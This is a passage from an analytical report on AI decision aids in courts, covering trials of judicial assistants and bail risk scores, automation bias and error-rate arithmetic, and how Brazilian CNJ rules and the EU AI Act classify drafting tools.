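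The best reason to want suggestions is that judges who work without them also treat similar cases differently. In Goiás, nine people had filed the same petition before three panels that did not know of each other's cases. In the war crimes experiment, the defendant's portrayal affected experienced federal judges. Liu cites a study of Israeli parole boards in which the chance of a favourable ruling was about 65% after a food break and fell almost to zero before the next one. Critics point out that the cases were not heard in random order, so hunger may explain much less of the drop than it appears to. But hardly anyone disputes that a case's result can depend on which judge hears it.

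Suppose a higher court has ruled that a photocopied signature doesn't prove consent, and 30 of the 200 judges in a region have missed the ruling. Customers whose cases go to those 30 lose, and not all of them can afford to appeal. A template that applies the ruling would show it to any of the 200 judges who gets such a case. This would clearly make treatment more equal, and the software would only have to judge whether a case is of this type.

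A language model is a less obvious way to achieve consistency. When given no arguments to consider, the set-ups in Suttle and Lillis' study gave their most common answer to a case in 71% to 97% of runs. When they were given arguments, changing the order usually made their answers less stable. 200 judges who each ask the same model about the same kind of dispute in their own words may get different answers. A court that wants consistency would do better to have people decide the legal question once and use the model only to adapt the approved text.

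When judges rely on the same suggestions, they also make the same mistakes, as they do with a shared summary tool. However, if somebody appeals, a higher court can find and correct one mistake in a template more easily than the separate habits of 30 judges.

### Speed in repetitive cases

The best evidence on speed comes from *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026), which reports a randomised trial with 1,559 trial judges in 118 courts in Pakistan. One group received JudgeGPT, an assistant that draws on Pakistani statutes and case law, and training on how to use it. A second group received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and a control group took only the general course. Because judges were assigned to groups at random, the results don't simply reflect the enthusiasm of judges who like new tools.

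Districts with more judges in the fully trained group resolved more cases. At the median level of exposure, the gain was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3% above the average. Judges didn't report working longer hours. Appeals fell slightly, and writing quality rose slightly, as scored by a language model whose ratings experts had validated. Mehmood and colleagues estimate that the judicial system saved about $38 for every dollar it spent on the tool, and at least $10 under cautious assumptions.

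The gain is credible and useful, but far smaller than what Peru's Amauta Pro saves on drafting alone. The researchers also built the tool. A fall in appeals is weak evidence that decisions are correct, because people may accept a wrong judgment if they can't afford to appeal.

JudgeGPT is mainly an aid to research and writing, and the trial did not test whether judges should receive a proposed outcome. Training on the tool increased its use fourfold compared with the general course, and shifted that use towards improving and summarising text and away from open legal questions, whose answers take more work to verify. The trial is therefore much better evidence for drafting help than for suggestions about who should win.

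Time saved can be a misleading measure for suggested decisions, because it increases when judges check them less carefully. Suppose a judge needs 40 minutes to write a decision in a repetitive case and 15 minutes to check a draft properly. If the draft is wrong, she discards it and spends the 40 minutes as well. Even if a third of the drafts are wrong, she averages about 28 minutes per case, which still saves almost 30% of her time. If she checks for only five minutes and overlooks half of the wrong drafts, the average falls to about 12 minutes, but one decision in six is wrong.

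## How a suggestion changes what the judge decides

A judge who receives a suggestion can accept a wrong one, which is automation bias, or reject a right one. Warnings about AI in courts mostly concern the first mistake, but the second can harm just as many people. A judge can also follow suggestions unevenly, for instance by accepting them more readily when they fit what she already believes about a group.

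### The error rate after review

Suppose a system suggests outcomes in 1,000 cases and gets 100 of them wrong. The judge corrects 60 of the wrong suggestions and accepts the other 40. She also overturns 18 of the 900 correct suggestions, so 58 of her decisions are wrong, or 5.8%.

The same calculation works for any system. If e is the share of suggestions that are wrong, d the share of those that the judge catches, and h the share of right suggestions that she wrongly overturns, the error rate after review is:

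e(1 − d) + (1 − e)h

In the example, e is 10%, d is 60% and h is 2%. The next table adds three other scenarios with invented rates, and its counts are per 1,000 cases.

| Situation | e | d | h | Wrong suggestions accepted | Right suggestions overturned | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 10% | 60% | 2% | 40 | 18 | 5.8% |
| Same system, suspicious judge | 10% | 80% | 8% | 20 | 72 | 9.2% |
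| Better system, trusting judge | 5% | 20% | 1% | 40 | about 10 | 5.0% |
| Very good system, judge as in the example | 2% | 60% | 2% | 8 | about 20 | 2.8% |

The suspicious judge catches the largest share of wrong suggestions but has the highest error rate. Right suggestions outnumber wrong ones nine to one, so even a small rise in h adds many errors. In the third row, the supplier has halved the system's errors, but the judge has relaxed so much that 40 wrong suggestions still get through.

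In the last row, the judge's review raises the error rate from 2% of suggestions to 2.8% of decisions. Review reduces errors only if e × d is larger than (1 − e) × h. This isn't a reason to sign every suggestion, because a court can't know that e is only 2% unless somebody checks.

The formula assumes that a judge who catches a wrong suggestion then decides the case correctly. If she gets 15 of those 60 cases wrong anyway, the error rate in the example rises from 5.8% to 7.3%.

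### The error rate without a suggestion

Whether 5.8% is a good result depends on how often the judge errs on her own. The system reduces her errors if she would otherwise err in 8% of cases, but increases them if she would err in 4%. A judge using the system would have to catch 68% of its wrong suggestions to match one who errs in 5% of cases unaided. A judge's unaided error rate is very hard to measure.

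Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues explain one reason, the selective labels problem, in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024). If a judge requires bail, nobody learns what the arrestee would have done without it, so nobody can count how often the judge required bail unnecessarily. The same problem leaves gaps in the data behind risk scores.

No later event settles who was right in the bank customer's claim. Successful appeals reveal only some errors, and the appeal court can also be wrong.

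When the correct sentence is unknown, researchers often use what judges usually do as a substitute. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), for example, compares sentences with the judges' average. All the models tested came closer to that average than the judges did, and the paper takes this as a sign that well-prompted models can sentence more accurately than judges. That conclusion is too generous to the models, because the average may itself be wrong. Suppose three judges give 12, 24 and 36 months for the same theft, and a model gives 26. The model is two months from the average of 24, while the judges differ from it by eight months on average. But if the right sentence is 12 months, the first judge was exactly right and the model was off by 14 months.

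Disagreement between judges sets a minimum for their error rate. If two judges decide the same 100 claims and reach opposite results in 20, one of them must be wrong in each of those 20, assuming that the law has a right answer. At least 20 of their 200 decisions, or 10%, are therefore wrong. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) reports much more disagreement between people than between language models. The models' agreement doesn't prove that they are right, since they can all make the same mistake, but it would be unfair to compare them with a judge who never errs. The paper also cites Eren and Mocan's finding that judges in Louisiana gave juveniles heavier sentences in the week after the state university's football team unexpectedly lost.

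### A risk score in Dane County

Ben-Michael and colleagues studied real bail decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin. At an arrestee's first hearing, the judge either releases him on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or sets cash bail. A risk score called the Public Safety Assessment uses his age and criminal history to rate how likely he is to miss a hearing, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A fixed formula then turns these ratings into a suggestion of signature bond or cash bail.

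The researchers randomly selected the cases in which the judge received the suggestion. Their interim data covered 1,891 cases, about 40% of the trial. The judge's decision matched the suggestion 70% of the time when the judge hadn't seen it and 75.5% of the time when the judge had. The difference (5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0) is unlikely to be due to chance.

In the published counts, the suggestion shifted decisions in both directions. When the suggestion was cash bail, the judge set bail in 43% of cases without seeing it and in 52% after seeing it. When the suggestion was release, the judge set bail in 15% of cases without seeing it and in 11% after seeing it. The two shifts almost cancelled out, so the overall share of arrestees who had to post bail only rose from 25% to 26%. A court that looked only at this total would have concluded that the suggestion had no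 influence.

Random assignment makes it possible to tell whether the decisions improved, even when the judge's error rate is unknown. Suppose each group has 1,000 arrestees, and about the same unknown number in each would return to court if released. Without the score, the judge releases 750 people, of whom 600 return. With it, the judge also releases 750, and 610 return. The score therefore leads the judge to release ten more people who return and ten fewer who don't. Releasing ten more who return also means ten fewer people face unnecessary bail, so the judge makes 20 fewer errors in all, although the total number of errors in each group remains unknown.

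In the real data, the error rate did not change significantly for missed hearings, new crimes or violent crimes. The judge's decisions moved closer to the suggestions, but the judge apparently followed wrong ones as well as right ones. The judge also did not become clearly better at choosing which suggestions to override.

The score would have done worse without a judge. No court used it that way, but Ben-Michael and colleagues could calculate upper and lower limits on its performance. Following the score alone would have meant setting bail for considerably more people who would have caused no trouble. The comparison also depends on how bad one considers each type of error. For violent crime, the judge alone was preferable even if an unnecessary bail order counted only about a third as much as a wrongful release. For missed hearings, the judge alone was preferable only if an unnecessary bail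 order counted at least 1.63 times as much. The researchers tried weights from a hundredth to a hundred, and none favoured the score alone.

They also gave the same facts to Llama 3, a 2024 language model, which was harsher than the judge too. That result is now out of date, and the model received only the facts that go into the score.

The trial may understate the score's influence, because the same judge decided cases with and without it and could have learned from one group how to decide the other. Still, the modest effect is consistent with *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in bail, sentencing and parole, which concludes that decision aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Much of the other research is observational, comparing cases on either side of a threshold or courts that adopted a score at different times. Ben-Michael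 and colleagues put Stevenson and Doleac's 2022 study of risk scores in this group. Such studies can cover more judges, but other changes in the courts can distort the comparison.

### Judging before or after the suggestion

Unlike the Dane County researchers, who varied whether the judge saw a suggestion, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues varied when people saw it (*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, 2024). They recruited 150 people from Spain online, without selecting for legal experience. Each person read three criminal cases with seven witness statements and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A fictitious AI system gave a rating that agreed with the witnesses in two cases and contradicted them in the third.

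One group gave its own judgment, then saw the AI's rating and confirmed or changed that judgment. The other group saw the AI's rating before giving its judgment.

| Share of participants who were right | Judged first | Saw the suggestion first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgment, where the suggestion was wrong | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Own judgment in both cases where the suggestion was right | 35.1% | 63.2% |
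| After confirming or changing the wrong suggestion | 43.2% | 34.2% |

People who had not yet seen the wrong suggestion judged much better than those who had. But most of this advantage disappeared once they saw it, and the remaining difference in the last row could easily be due to chance. The second row is evidence for showing the suggestion first, because people who saw a right suggestion did much better than those without one.

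Only 25 of the 150 participants accepted the wrong rating. In the group that judged first, 32 of 74 gave the right answer at the end and ten accepted the wrong one, so the other 32 must have chosen "medium", the only option left. The suggestion made many people unsure without convincing them. A judge deciding who wins a claim has no middle option. But if she is setting damages or a sentence, a wrong suggestion could move her decision halfway towards it even though she rejected it.

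In a second experiment, Agudo and colleagues gave 260 Spanish speakers nine cases with clearer evidence and asked them to rate the probability of guilt from 0 to 100. Three of the cases came with wrong suggestions. When the witnesses in these cases pointed to innocence, people who judged first gave an average rating of 18, while those who had already seen the wrong suggestion gave 28. When the witnesses pointed to guilt, the averages were 80 and 71. Right suggestions no longer made a significant difference, probably because the evidence was already clear. Again, judging first didn't protect people once they saw the wrong suggestion. In both groups, only about 30% ended up with the right answer in all three cases with wrong suggestions.

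Agudo and colleagues attribute the effect to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. They also cite an earlier experiment on pretrial risk by Green and Chen, in which people who made their own estimate before seeing the algorithm's were the most accurate group. So there is fairly good evidence that judging first helps, but mixed evidence that the benefit lasts once people see the suggestion.

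Acceptance seems to be much higher in practice. In Catalonia, a system called RisCanvi rates prisoners' risk of reoffending, and officials depart from its rating in only 3.2% of cases, according to research cited by Agudo and colleagues. Only 18% of the prisoners it classes as high-risk go on to reoffend. These figures alone don't show severe automation bias, because the 18% covers only high-risk ratings, and most of the other ratings could be right. The 96.8% agreement also can't be compared directly with the 25 in 150 from the experiment, which counts only wrong suggestions. Excessive agreement is still plausible, because officials who change a RisCanvi rating need a second person to validate the change, which makes disagreeing more work than agreeing.

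### Following suggestions unevenly

Even if a system is equally accurate for everyone, a judge can make its results unequal. Suppose suggestions are wrong in 10% of cases for two groups of the same size, and the judge overturns 2% of the right ones in both. If she catches 80% of the wrong suggestions for one group but only 40% for the other, her error rates are 3.8% and 7.8%. The overall rate of 5.8%, the same as in the first example, doesn't show that people in the second group are about twice as likely to get a wrong decision.

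In a 2022 study of public-sector decisions, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc use the term "selective adherence" for people's tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype than when it contradicts one. Agudo and colleagues describe an experiment by Green and Chen in which participants followed the algorithm more when it rated a Black defendant as high-risk or a white defendant as low-risk. Wrong suggestions would then tend to keep Black defendants in custody and release white ones, even if the algorithm made each type of error equally often for both groups.

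In Dane County, showing the judge the score did not significantly change the error rate for white or non-white arrestees, or for men or women. But only about 400 of the cases involved women, and the trial could have missed small differences. Decisions based on the score alone were especially likely to set unnecessary bail for non-white arrestees, so the judge's willingness to override it mattered most for them.

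Errors can be uneven even without prejudice. If a judge checks drafts more carefully when the lawyer has written a good petition, she will catch more errors for people with good lawyers. Averaging d over all cases would hide this too.

### Judges with a language model

The JudgeGPT trial in Pakistan is much larger than these experiments and took place during judges' daily work. Mehmood and colleagues gave 1,197 judges the assistant and specific training, gave 180 the assistant and a general course, and kept 182 as a control group. JudgeGPT runs on models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, searches about 129,000 court decisions and statutes, and lets the judge open each cited passage from a footnote.

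The researchers could read what the judges typed. Nearly 60% of the requests asked for information, such as an explanation of a legal concept. In about a fifth, the judge had apparently already reached a conclusion and wanted help with the text. In another fifth, the judge handed over part of the substance, for example by asking what the right decision was or requesting an order with little input.

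The last kind of request most resembles a suggested decision, and it was rare compared with the judges' caseload. By week 40, a judge with the specific training had sent a little over 200 requests on average. At the average pace of 115 decisions a month, the same judge would have decided more than 1,000 cases in that time. That is one request of any kind for every five cases, and one of the last kind in at most one case in 25. If 10% of the answers to requests of the last kind had been wrong and the judges had accepted them all, the errors would have affected about 0.4% of their decisions.

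Appeal rates are not sensitive enough to detect an effect this small. A typical increase in the share of trained judges lowered the appeal rate by less than 1% of its average, and the drop is not statistically significant under the strictest corrections. These appeals also go to a different judge within the trial courts, and Mehmood and colleagues note that reversals by higher courts may take several years to appear.

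The evidence for better writing comes from a GPT model that compared judgments written by the same judge before and after the course. It rated the later judgment better in about 59% of comparisons for judges with JudgeGPT and specific training, against 42% in the control group. GPT models may rate text more highly when it was written with the help of other GPT models, so two Pakistani lawyers' check of a sample is useful. Their combined view matched the model's rating 71% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other (73%). But the comparison mainly assesses how well a judgment presents the facts and reasons, and a well-presented judgment can still reach the wrong outcome.

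The researchers also checked the judgments for bias by scoring language hostile to women or favourable to Islam, and found no systematic change. This makes a large effect on how judges write about women or Islam less likely, but the scores don't measure whether judges caught wrong answers equally often for everyone.

The estimate of cases resolved comes from a narrower comparison than readers might expect from the figure of 1,559 judges. According to Mehmood and colleagues' registered plan, 979 judges signed up in February 2024. The researchers gave 487 of them access first and scheduled the other 492 for September. At the end of the year, they compared districts with many early users to districts with few. In the median district, about 20% of judges were early users. If the whole 6.3% gain in resolved cases came from those judges, they must have resolved roughly 30% more cases on average.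 That is a large increase from a tool they consulted about once every five cases, so the true gain may be smaller. But the second group also had access in the last months of the year, which would make the measured difference too small.

In the follow-up survey, 55% of judges in the control group said they used generative AI frequently, and access with specific training raised this by 13 percentage points. The trial therefore compares more AI use with less, and better training with worse. We can't estimate e, d or h from it, because nobody recorded which of the assistant's answers were wrong and what the judges did with them.

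Judges who had the specific training, a three-week course, more often decided first and then asked JudgeGPT to put the decision into words. All the judges kept the power to decide, but the course changed how they used it.

### Two ways of working in São Paulo

The two São Paulo judges whom Folhapress interviewed in June 2026 use the two sequences that Agudo and colleagues compared. Madeira Dezem decides first and then requests a draft. In repetitive cases, Corcioli sometimes starts from the system's output and checks it against the case file.

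The participants who judged first in the experiment lost most of their lead when they then saw a contradictory suggestion. Madeira Dezem's method avoids this problem because his model doesn't propose an outcome, so his error rate on the outcome should be close to what it would be without AI.

But right suggestions can't help the judge either. If he overlooks a document and decides for the bank, the model will write a persuasive judgment for the bank, and reading it may make him more confident. The draft gives him no reason to go back to the file. He could ask for the best argument against his decision before he signs, but the experiments suggest that he would then sometimes abandon a correct decision.

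Corcioli's method depends on all three quantities in the formula. Because his instruction already contains his usual positions, e may be very low in repetitive cases. A judge writing the same decision for the 300th time also makes mistakes, and could well make more than the system does.

The danger is that the errors fall on a few people. Suppose 950 of 1,000 claims against banks are alike, and the drafts get ten of them wrong. The other 50 differ in an important way, such as a forged signature, and the drafts get 30 of them wrong by treating these cases like the rest. Even so, e is only 4%. Corcioli's office catches five of the ten ordinary errors but only six of the other 30, because those drafts look like hundreds of good ones. That leaves 29 wrong decisions, an error rate of 2.9%, which many courts would welcome. But 24 of the 50 people with an unusual case get the wrong decision, compared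 with five of the other 950.

This example is invented, but unchecked drafts already cause errors in real offices. An assistant in a state court told Folhapress that a colleague had become much more productive with AI but had also started making errors. Their judge, the assistant said, did not review the work carefully. The same assistant had once found a judgment that named witnesses unconnected to the case. The office corrected it only after a party complained.

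For repetitive cases, a sensible compromise would be for the judge to read the petition and the reply, write down who should win, and only then open the draft. If the draft reaches a different result, she should go back to the file before changing her mind, because participants in Agudo and colleagues' study often gave up a right answer after seeing a wrong suggestion.

### From volunteers to judges

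Most experiments on order use volunteers, because courts are reluctant to let researchers show judges wrong suggestions in real cases. Agudo and colleagues defend using volunteers by citing Green and Chen, who report that laypeople and professionals behave alike in this type of task.

A suggested decision may pull a judge's own decision toward it, an effect called anchoring. Liu mentions experiments in which a roll of rigged dice influenced sentences for identical facts. Thomson Reuters describes a study of 167 US federal magistrate judges in which anchoring and the framing of a question affected their decisions. If an irrelevant number can influence a judge, a suggestion presented as relevant to the case probably can too.

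But similar behaviour in one task doesn't guarantee it in another. In the war crimes experiment that Posner and Saran repeated with GPT-4o, students had responded differently from the federal judges. Judges also have to give reasons, they hear lawyers argue both sides, and they know that a higher court may read what they write, all of which should help them catch wrong suggestions. The volunteers had the advantage of reading only three or nine short cases with the evidence on one page, while a Brazilian judge has thousands of cases and may have seen the system be right all week.

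The effect therefore probably runs in the same direction for judges, but a court can't use the drop from 66% to 37% to predict how large it would be among its own judges.

The Dane County trial avoids this problem because it involved real decisions, and the suggestion influenced the judge much less there. But the suggestion was a score, which a judge can ignore without any extra work. The judge overrode it in almost half of the cases in which it suggested bail. A judge who disagrees with a finished draft has to write a new one, and an experiment that asks people to click "confirm" or "modify" doesn't measure how often a tired judge will decide that the draft is good enough.

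## Where rules separate support from decision

Court rules on AI commonly allow software to support a judge but not to replace one. A draft judgment is hard to classify under such a rule because it needs only a signature to become a decision. Suppose a model reads the file in the bank customer's case and drafts a judgment dismissing her claim, finding that the copied signature proves she agreed to the insurance. The judge reads the draft, changes two sentences and signs it. Whether the model supported or made this decision depends on whether one considers the task the software performed, the effect of its output on the customer, or the judge's role.

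### What Brazilian courts may not use

Brazil classifies AI systems in courts mainly by their task. Under the CNJ's *Resolução Nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025), which took effect in July 2025, a system is either banned, high-risk or low-risk. The CNJ's *Resolução Nº 674, de 25 de março de 2026* (2026) left the bans and risk classes unchanged and amended only the membership of the national committee that supervises the rules. The committee now has three members of the CNJ instead of two, and one of them must be the member responsible for personal data.

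Of the four bans in Article 10, the one most relevant to drafting covers systems whose results nobody can review and systems that leave users completely dependent on a result they can't change. Almost any drafting tool complies, because the judge can edit the text. The ban concerns what the software allows, so it doesn't cover a judge who could change every draft but never does. The judge in Balsas whose output rose to 969 decisions a month may have broken other duties, but nothing suggests that his tool stopped him from correcting its drafts.

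Courts also may not justify a decision with a system that predicts crime or reoffending by assessing people's personality, characteristics or behaviour. A Brazilian judge therefore could not justify a bail decision with the ratings for new crimes and violent crimes in the risk score that judges used in Dane County. The score's rating for missed hearings is probably outside the ban, since missing a hearing isn't a crime, but it would count as high-risk profiling. The same provision bans using personal profiles to justify decisions in labour cases.

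The words "in the reasons" leave a gap in the ban. *Mapeando riscos da IA no Poder Judiciário Brasileiro* (Caballero, Meier and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a September 2024 draft of the rules that did not include them. Under the final text, a judge who looks at a banned score but doesn't mention it could argue that he never used it in his reasons. That reading would defeat the purpose of the ban, because a score can influence a judge just as much when he doesn't mention it.

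A further ban covers systems that rank people by their behaviour, social situation or personality to assess how plausible their claims or testimony are. It would probably cover a tool that rates the bank customer as less credible because she has sued three companies before, but it does not cover a tool that flags petitions with identical wording. Courts that use software to detect misuse of the courts therefore have to check whether it assesses petitions or people. The last ban, on recognising emotions from biometric data, would stop a court from using software to check a witness's face for signs of lying.

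### The two risk classes

An annex sorts the permitted uses into five high-risk categories (AR1 to AR5) and eight low-risk ones (BR1 to BR8). The table leaves out biometric monitoring (AR5) and court statistics (BR6).

| Category | Use | Condition or limit |
|---|---|---|
| AR1 | Identifying profiles and behaviour patterns of people | Excludes uses with minimal or controlled risk |
| AR2 | Assessing and weighing evidence in contested cases | Especially if this can directly influence the decision |
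| AR3 | Interpreting facts as crimes | Excludes routine work in carrying out sentences |
| AR4 | Forming conclusive judgments on how law or precedent applies to concrete facts, including damages | None |
| BR1 | Routine orders, classification, grouping, summaries | A responsible person supervises |
| BR2 | Detecting patterns in decisions, departures from them, and relevant precedents | Does not replace human assessment |
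| BR3 | Statistical reports and analyses to inform the judge | No moral assessment of evidence or people |
| BR4 | Producing supporting texts for judicial acts | The judge instructs, supervises and finalises |
| BR5 | Improving earlier human work, or preparing for a high-risk task | An improvement may not materially change the result |
| BR7, BR8 | Transcription, anonymisation | Someone reviews the transcript |

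A court's duties depend on the system's risk class. For a high-risk system, the court must assess the impact on fundamental rights, publish the conclusions and, where possible, let the bar, prosecutors and public defenders follow the assessment. It must also meet stricter requirements for data, documentation and logs, and register the system before development begins. For a low-risk system, the court only has to register basic information before putting it into use and check from time to time that it still belongs in that class.

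For judges with their own subscriptions, the risk class can determine whether they may use AI at all. The CNJ prohibits using private or external language models for high-risk purposes. According to Queiroz, the manual from the Rio judges' school also bars private systems from high-risk tasks, but allows courts' own systems to perform them with authorisation and controls. More than half of the judges who use AI pay for a subscription themselves. If drafting a judgment is high-risk, these judges break the rules each time they have ChatGPT draft one. If it is low-risk, they may do so when their court offers no specially adapted tool, provided they complete the training, report their use and protect confidential data.

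The annex is lenient on tools that work before the judge has read anything. Sorting and summaries are both low-risk under BR1, although assigning a case to the wrong theme can suspend it and a summary can leave out the customer's objection. Barboza and Buss criticise this gap. BR1 requires a responsible person to supervise the work, but that person rarely sees the cases a system has missed.

The resolution does take account of effects in Article 17, which lists what the national committee must consider when it updates the annex. One item is whether a system's harmful results are hard to reverse, in particular when the system automatically moves cases along in a significant way. Software that forwards a case without human action fits this description quite well. But Article 17 guides the committee's revisions of the categories. A court that classifies its own sorting tool can find "classification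 and grouping" in BR1 without considering the tool's effects.

### One draft judgment in three categories

The draft in the bank customer's case fits AR4 almost word for word. It states a rule on consent, applies it to a particular contract and concludes that she gets no refund. It also weighs a copied signature as evidence, which falls under AR2. The draft stays in these categories even though the judge has the last word, because the annex covers systems that support a user in performing the listed activities as well as those that perform them.

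The same draft fits BR4 if the court describes it as a supporting text, because the judge requested, checked and finalised it, and BR4 expressly mentions decisions on the merits. That description makes the draft low-risk, although its content is unchanged.

Under BR5, a court can label the draft low-risk in two more ways. It can call the draft preparation for the judge's own application of the law, since BR5 covers tasks that prepare for high-risk ones. If the judge first wrote a note saying "dismiss, signature proves consent" and the model turned it into four pages, the court can also call the draft an improvement of earlier human work. The result is still a dismissal, but the model supplied nearly all of the reasons, and BR5 doesn't make clear whether the "result" includes them.

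Preparing for a judge's decision cannot be enough to place a system under BR5. Brazilian judges must always review and take responsibility for a decision, so everything a lawful system produces is preparation in that sense, and no permitted system would ever fall under AR4. BR5 makes more sense if preparation means a separate earlier step, such as listing the dates of the bank's charges, and excludes text that already contains the conclusion.

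BR4 is harder to dismiss, because the CNJ obviously wanted judges to be able to use drafting tools without the full set of high-risk duties. But the wording of its condition has changed. The September 2024 draft classed supporting texts as low-risk as long as the judge handled the supervision and the final version, "as well as" the decisions on preliminary issues and the merits. The judge had to make those decisions, and the model could only help write them up. By December 2024, a draft published by the CNJ (2025) already had the final wording, which requires the text to follow the judge's instructions, "especially" the decisions on preliminary issues and the merits.

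On a strict reading of this, the judge's instructions must contain the decision on the merits, so the change was only stylistic. On a loose reading, drafts on the merits are low-risk as long as the judge gives some instruction and finalises the text. Of the two São Paulo judges, Madeira Dezem tells the model who wins, so his drafts satisfy either reading. Corcioli's general instruction for repetitive cases satisfies the loose reading but probably not the strict one, because nobody has decided this customer's case when the model starts writing.

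The strict reading seems better because it keeps AR4 and BR4 distinct. Under that reading, AR4 covers a model that concludes who should win, and BR4 covers a model that writes up the judge's conclusion. The loose reading would put the same act in both classes, and the annex has no rule for a system that fits both. But the text doesn't require the strict reading, and a court with a backlog has good reason to prefer the loose one.

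AR3 also became narrower between the September 2024 draft and the final resolution. The draft treated interpreting facts for the purpose of applying the law as high-risk in any kind of case. The final version covers only the interpretation of facts as crimes or similar offences. Under the draft, a model that found the customer had consented would have been high-risk for that reason alone. Now the court would have to place it in another category, such as AR2 or AR4, to classify it as high-risk.

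### Courts that classify their own tools

Each court classifies the systems it develops or buys. The national committee sets the criteria and can reclassify a system, on its own initiative or at someone's reasoned request, but it doesn't approve each classification in advance. According to minutes published by the CNJ (2025), in September 2025 a working group of the committee was to revise the annex and design a classification procedure. The stated aim was to give courts a protocol for their own analysis, not to validate their systems. The March 2026 amendment did not change the annex.

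This arrangement makes sense because a court knows its tools and how its staff use them, and a single committee could hardly examine more than 150 projects in detail. But the court has to pay for the impact assessment and may have to wait for it, so it benefits from the low-risk label.

Caballero and colleagues, at a research centre in Brasília, used the same descriptions to classify the 140 projects on the CNJ's platform under the September 2024 draft. Eight descriptions were too thin to classify. Of the other 132 projects, 91 were only low-risk, 26 were only high-risk and two were banned. The remaining 13 apparently had functions in both risk classes. The researchers thought the stricter duties should apply to these 13, which would make about 30% of the classifiable projects high-risk.

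The researchers were unsure how to read the draft rules when classifying the projects, so they agreed to treat every tool that supports or influences the drafting of judicial documents as high-risk, even though the rules had a low-risk category for supporting texts. They also suggested moving that category to the high-risk class, to cover tools that form conclusive judgments on the law, but the CNJ kept it as low-risk. Only three of the projects used generative AI at the time, so the choice affected far fewer tools then than it does now.

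Intelligentia, a project of the federal court for Rio de Janeiro and Espírito Santo, identifies cases that courts must suspend because of a pending theme and suggests which theme applies. Caballero and colleagues treated sorting tools in general as low-risk but classed this one as high-risk, because matching a case to a theme applies precedent to facts. The high-risk label fits the harm a wrong theme can do to the bank customer. Under the final resolution, a court could more easily defend a low-risk label, because the CNJ added the detection of relevant precedents to BR2.

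The researchers classified two projects as banned, and both classifications are debatable. One project was a tool from the court of Ceará to predict whether a victim of domestic violence would suffer violence again. It estimates the risk of reoffending, so it comes close to the text of the ban, but its purpose is to protect someone, and a ban that stops judges from recognising danger could lead to deaths. The other looked for false claims about elections on social media and sent out corrections, and it's hard to see how this predicts crime. The classifications were a first attempt based on short descriptions, and the researchers invited courts to contest them.

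The regional labour court of Rio Grande do Sul, known as TRT4, has published a real set of classifications. In May 2026, according to TRT4's *Ata de reunião Subcomitê de Governança de Inteligência Artificial* (2026), the court's AI committee went through nine tools:

| Tool | Class | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Galileu (drafting) | Low | BR1, BR4, BR8 |
| e-menta | Low | BR1, BR4 |
| Case clustering | Low | BR1 |
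| I-Con | Low | BR6 |
| Google Meet and Zoom | Low | BR7 |
| Chat-JT | High | AR2, AR3, AR4 |
| NotebookLM | High | AR2, AR3, AR4 |
| Gemini | High | AR2, AR3, AR4 |

Galileu is the tool closest to the bank customer's draft. TRT4's *Treinamento Galileu 2º Grau* (2026) announces a 400-place course to teach assistants and judges to prepare draft judgments with it and so reduce the backlog. The court classified Galileu as low-risk under BR4. Chat-JT, a chat tool for the labour courts, is high-risk because its users can converse with it freely.

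So the committee treats Chat-JT as high-risk even when a judge only asks it for a synonym, and Galileu as low-risk even when it drafts a whole judgment. This has some logic, because a tool with fixed functions is easier to test and restrict than a free chat, which will accept any question, including who should win. But a tool that limits what users can ask may still produce output that comes close to the decision. If Galileu proposes the outcome as well as the wording, its draft does more of the judge's work than most chat answers.

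The classification also depends on whether the text follows the judge's instructions, as BR4 requires, and the court can't check that from the software alone. The Galileu course was also open to assistants and interns. An assistant can pass on what the judge has decided, but he can also start the draft himself, in which case the judge's first contact with the case may be a finished text. New functions can also change the classification. The training notice mentions a review of drafts on four points, from spelling to whether a type of motion called *embargos* is admissible. Correcting spelling is clearly BR5, but admissibility is a legal question, and a tool that answers it for a particular case is at least close to AR4.

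Google's Gemini and NotebookLM raise a different problem. The CNJ prohibits the use of external language models for high-risk purposes, and both tools appear to be external because TRT4 has them through its contract with Google. Yet TRT4 classified both as tools that support high-risk purposes, and the minutes record no restriction on using them. The best way to reconcile the classification with the prohibition is to apply the prohibition to each use rather than to the whole tool. A judge at TRT4 could then have Gemini shorten a paragraph but not weigh the testimony. Gemini is the most popular tool among Brazilian judges who use AI, and compliance with such a rule would depend on what each judge types.

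### The EU's high-risk list and its exceptions

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also classifies a system first by its task. Point 8(a) of its Annex III makes a system high-risk if it is intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a concrete set of facts. The draft in the customer's case does all of this. Courts and suppliers were to meet the high-risk duties from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027.

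The Act differs most from the Brazilian annex on research and summaries. A tool that condenses the bank's 200 pages is low-risk in Brazil. In the EU it is arguably high-risk, because it helps the judge to research and interpret the facts. A supplier could object that point 8(a) joins research, interpretation and application with "and", so a tool must do all three to be high-risk. Recital 61, which explains the provision, weakens this argument. It exempts purely ancillary administrative work that does not affect the administration of justice in individual cases, such as anonymisation and communication between staff. A summary that omits the customer's refusal can affect her case.

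Article 6(3) contains broader exceptions. A listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. This applies if the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves finished human work, detects patterns in earlier decisions or departures from them without replacing human assessment, or performs a preparatory task. A system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of these conditions.

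These exceptions resemble BR2 and BR5, but in the EU they apply only if the system doesn't materially influence the outcome. Brazil sets no such condition in the part of BR5 on preparatory tasks. A supplier in the EU might also call the customer's draft preparatory, but the experiments on suggestions make it hard to argue that a draft with a recommendation to dismiss the claim doesn't materially influence the outcome.

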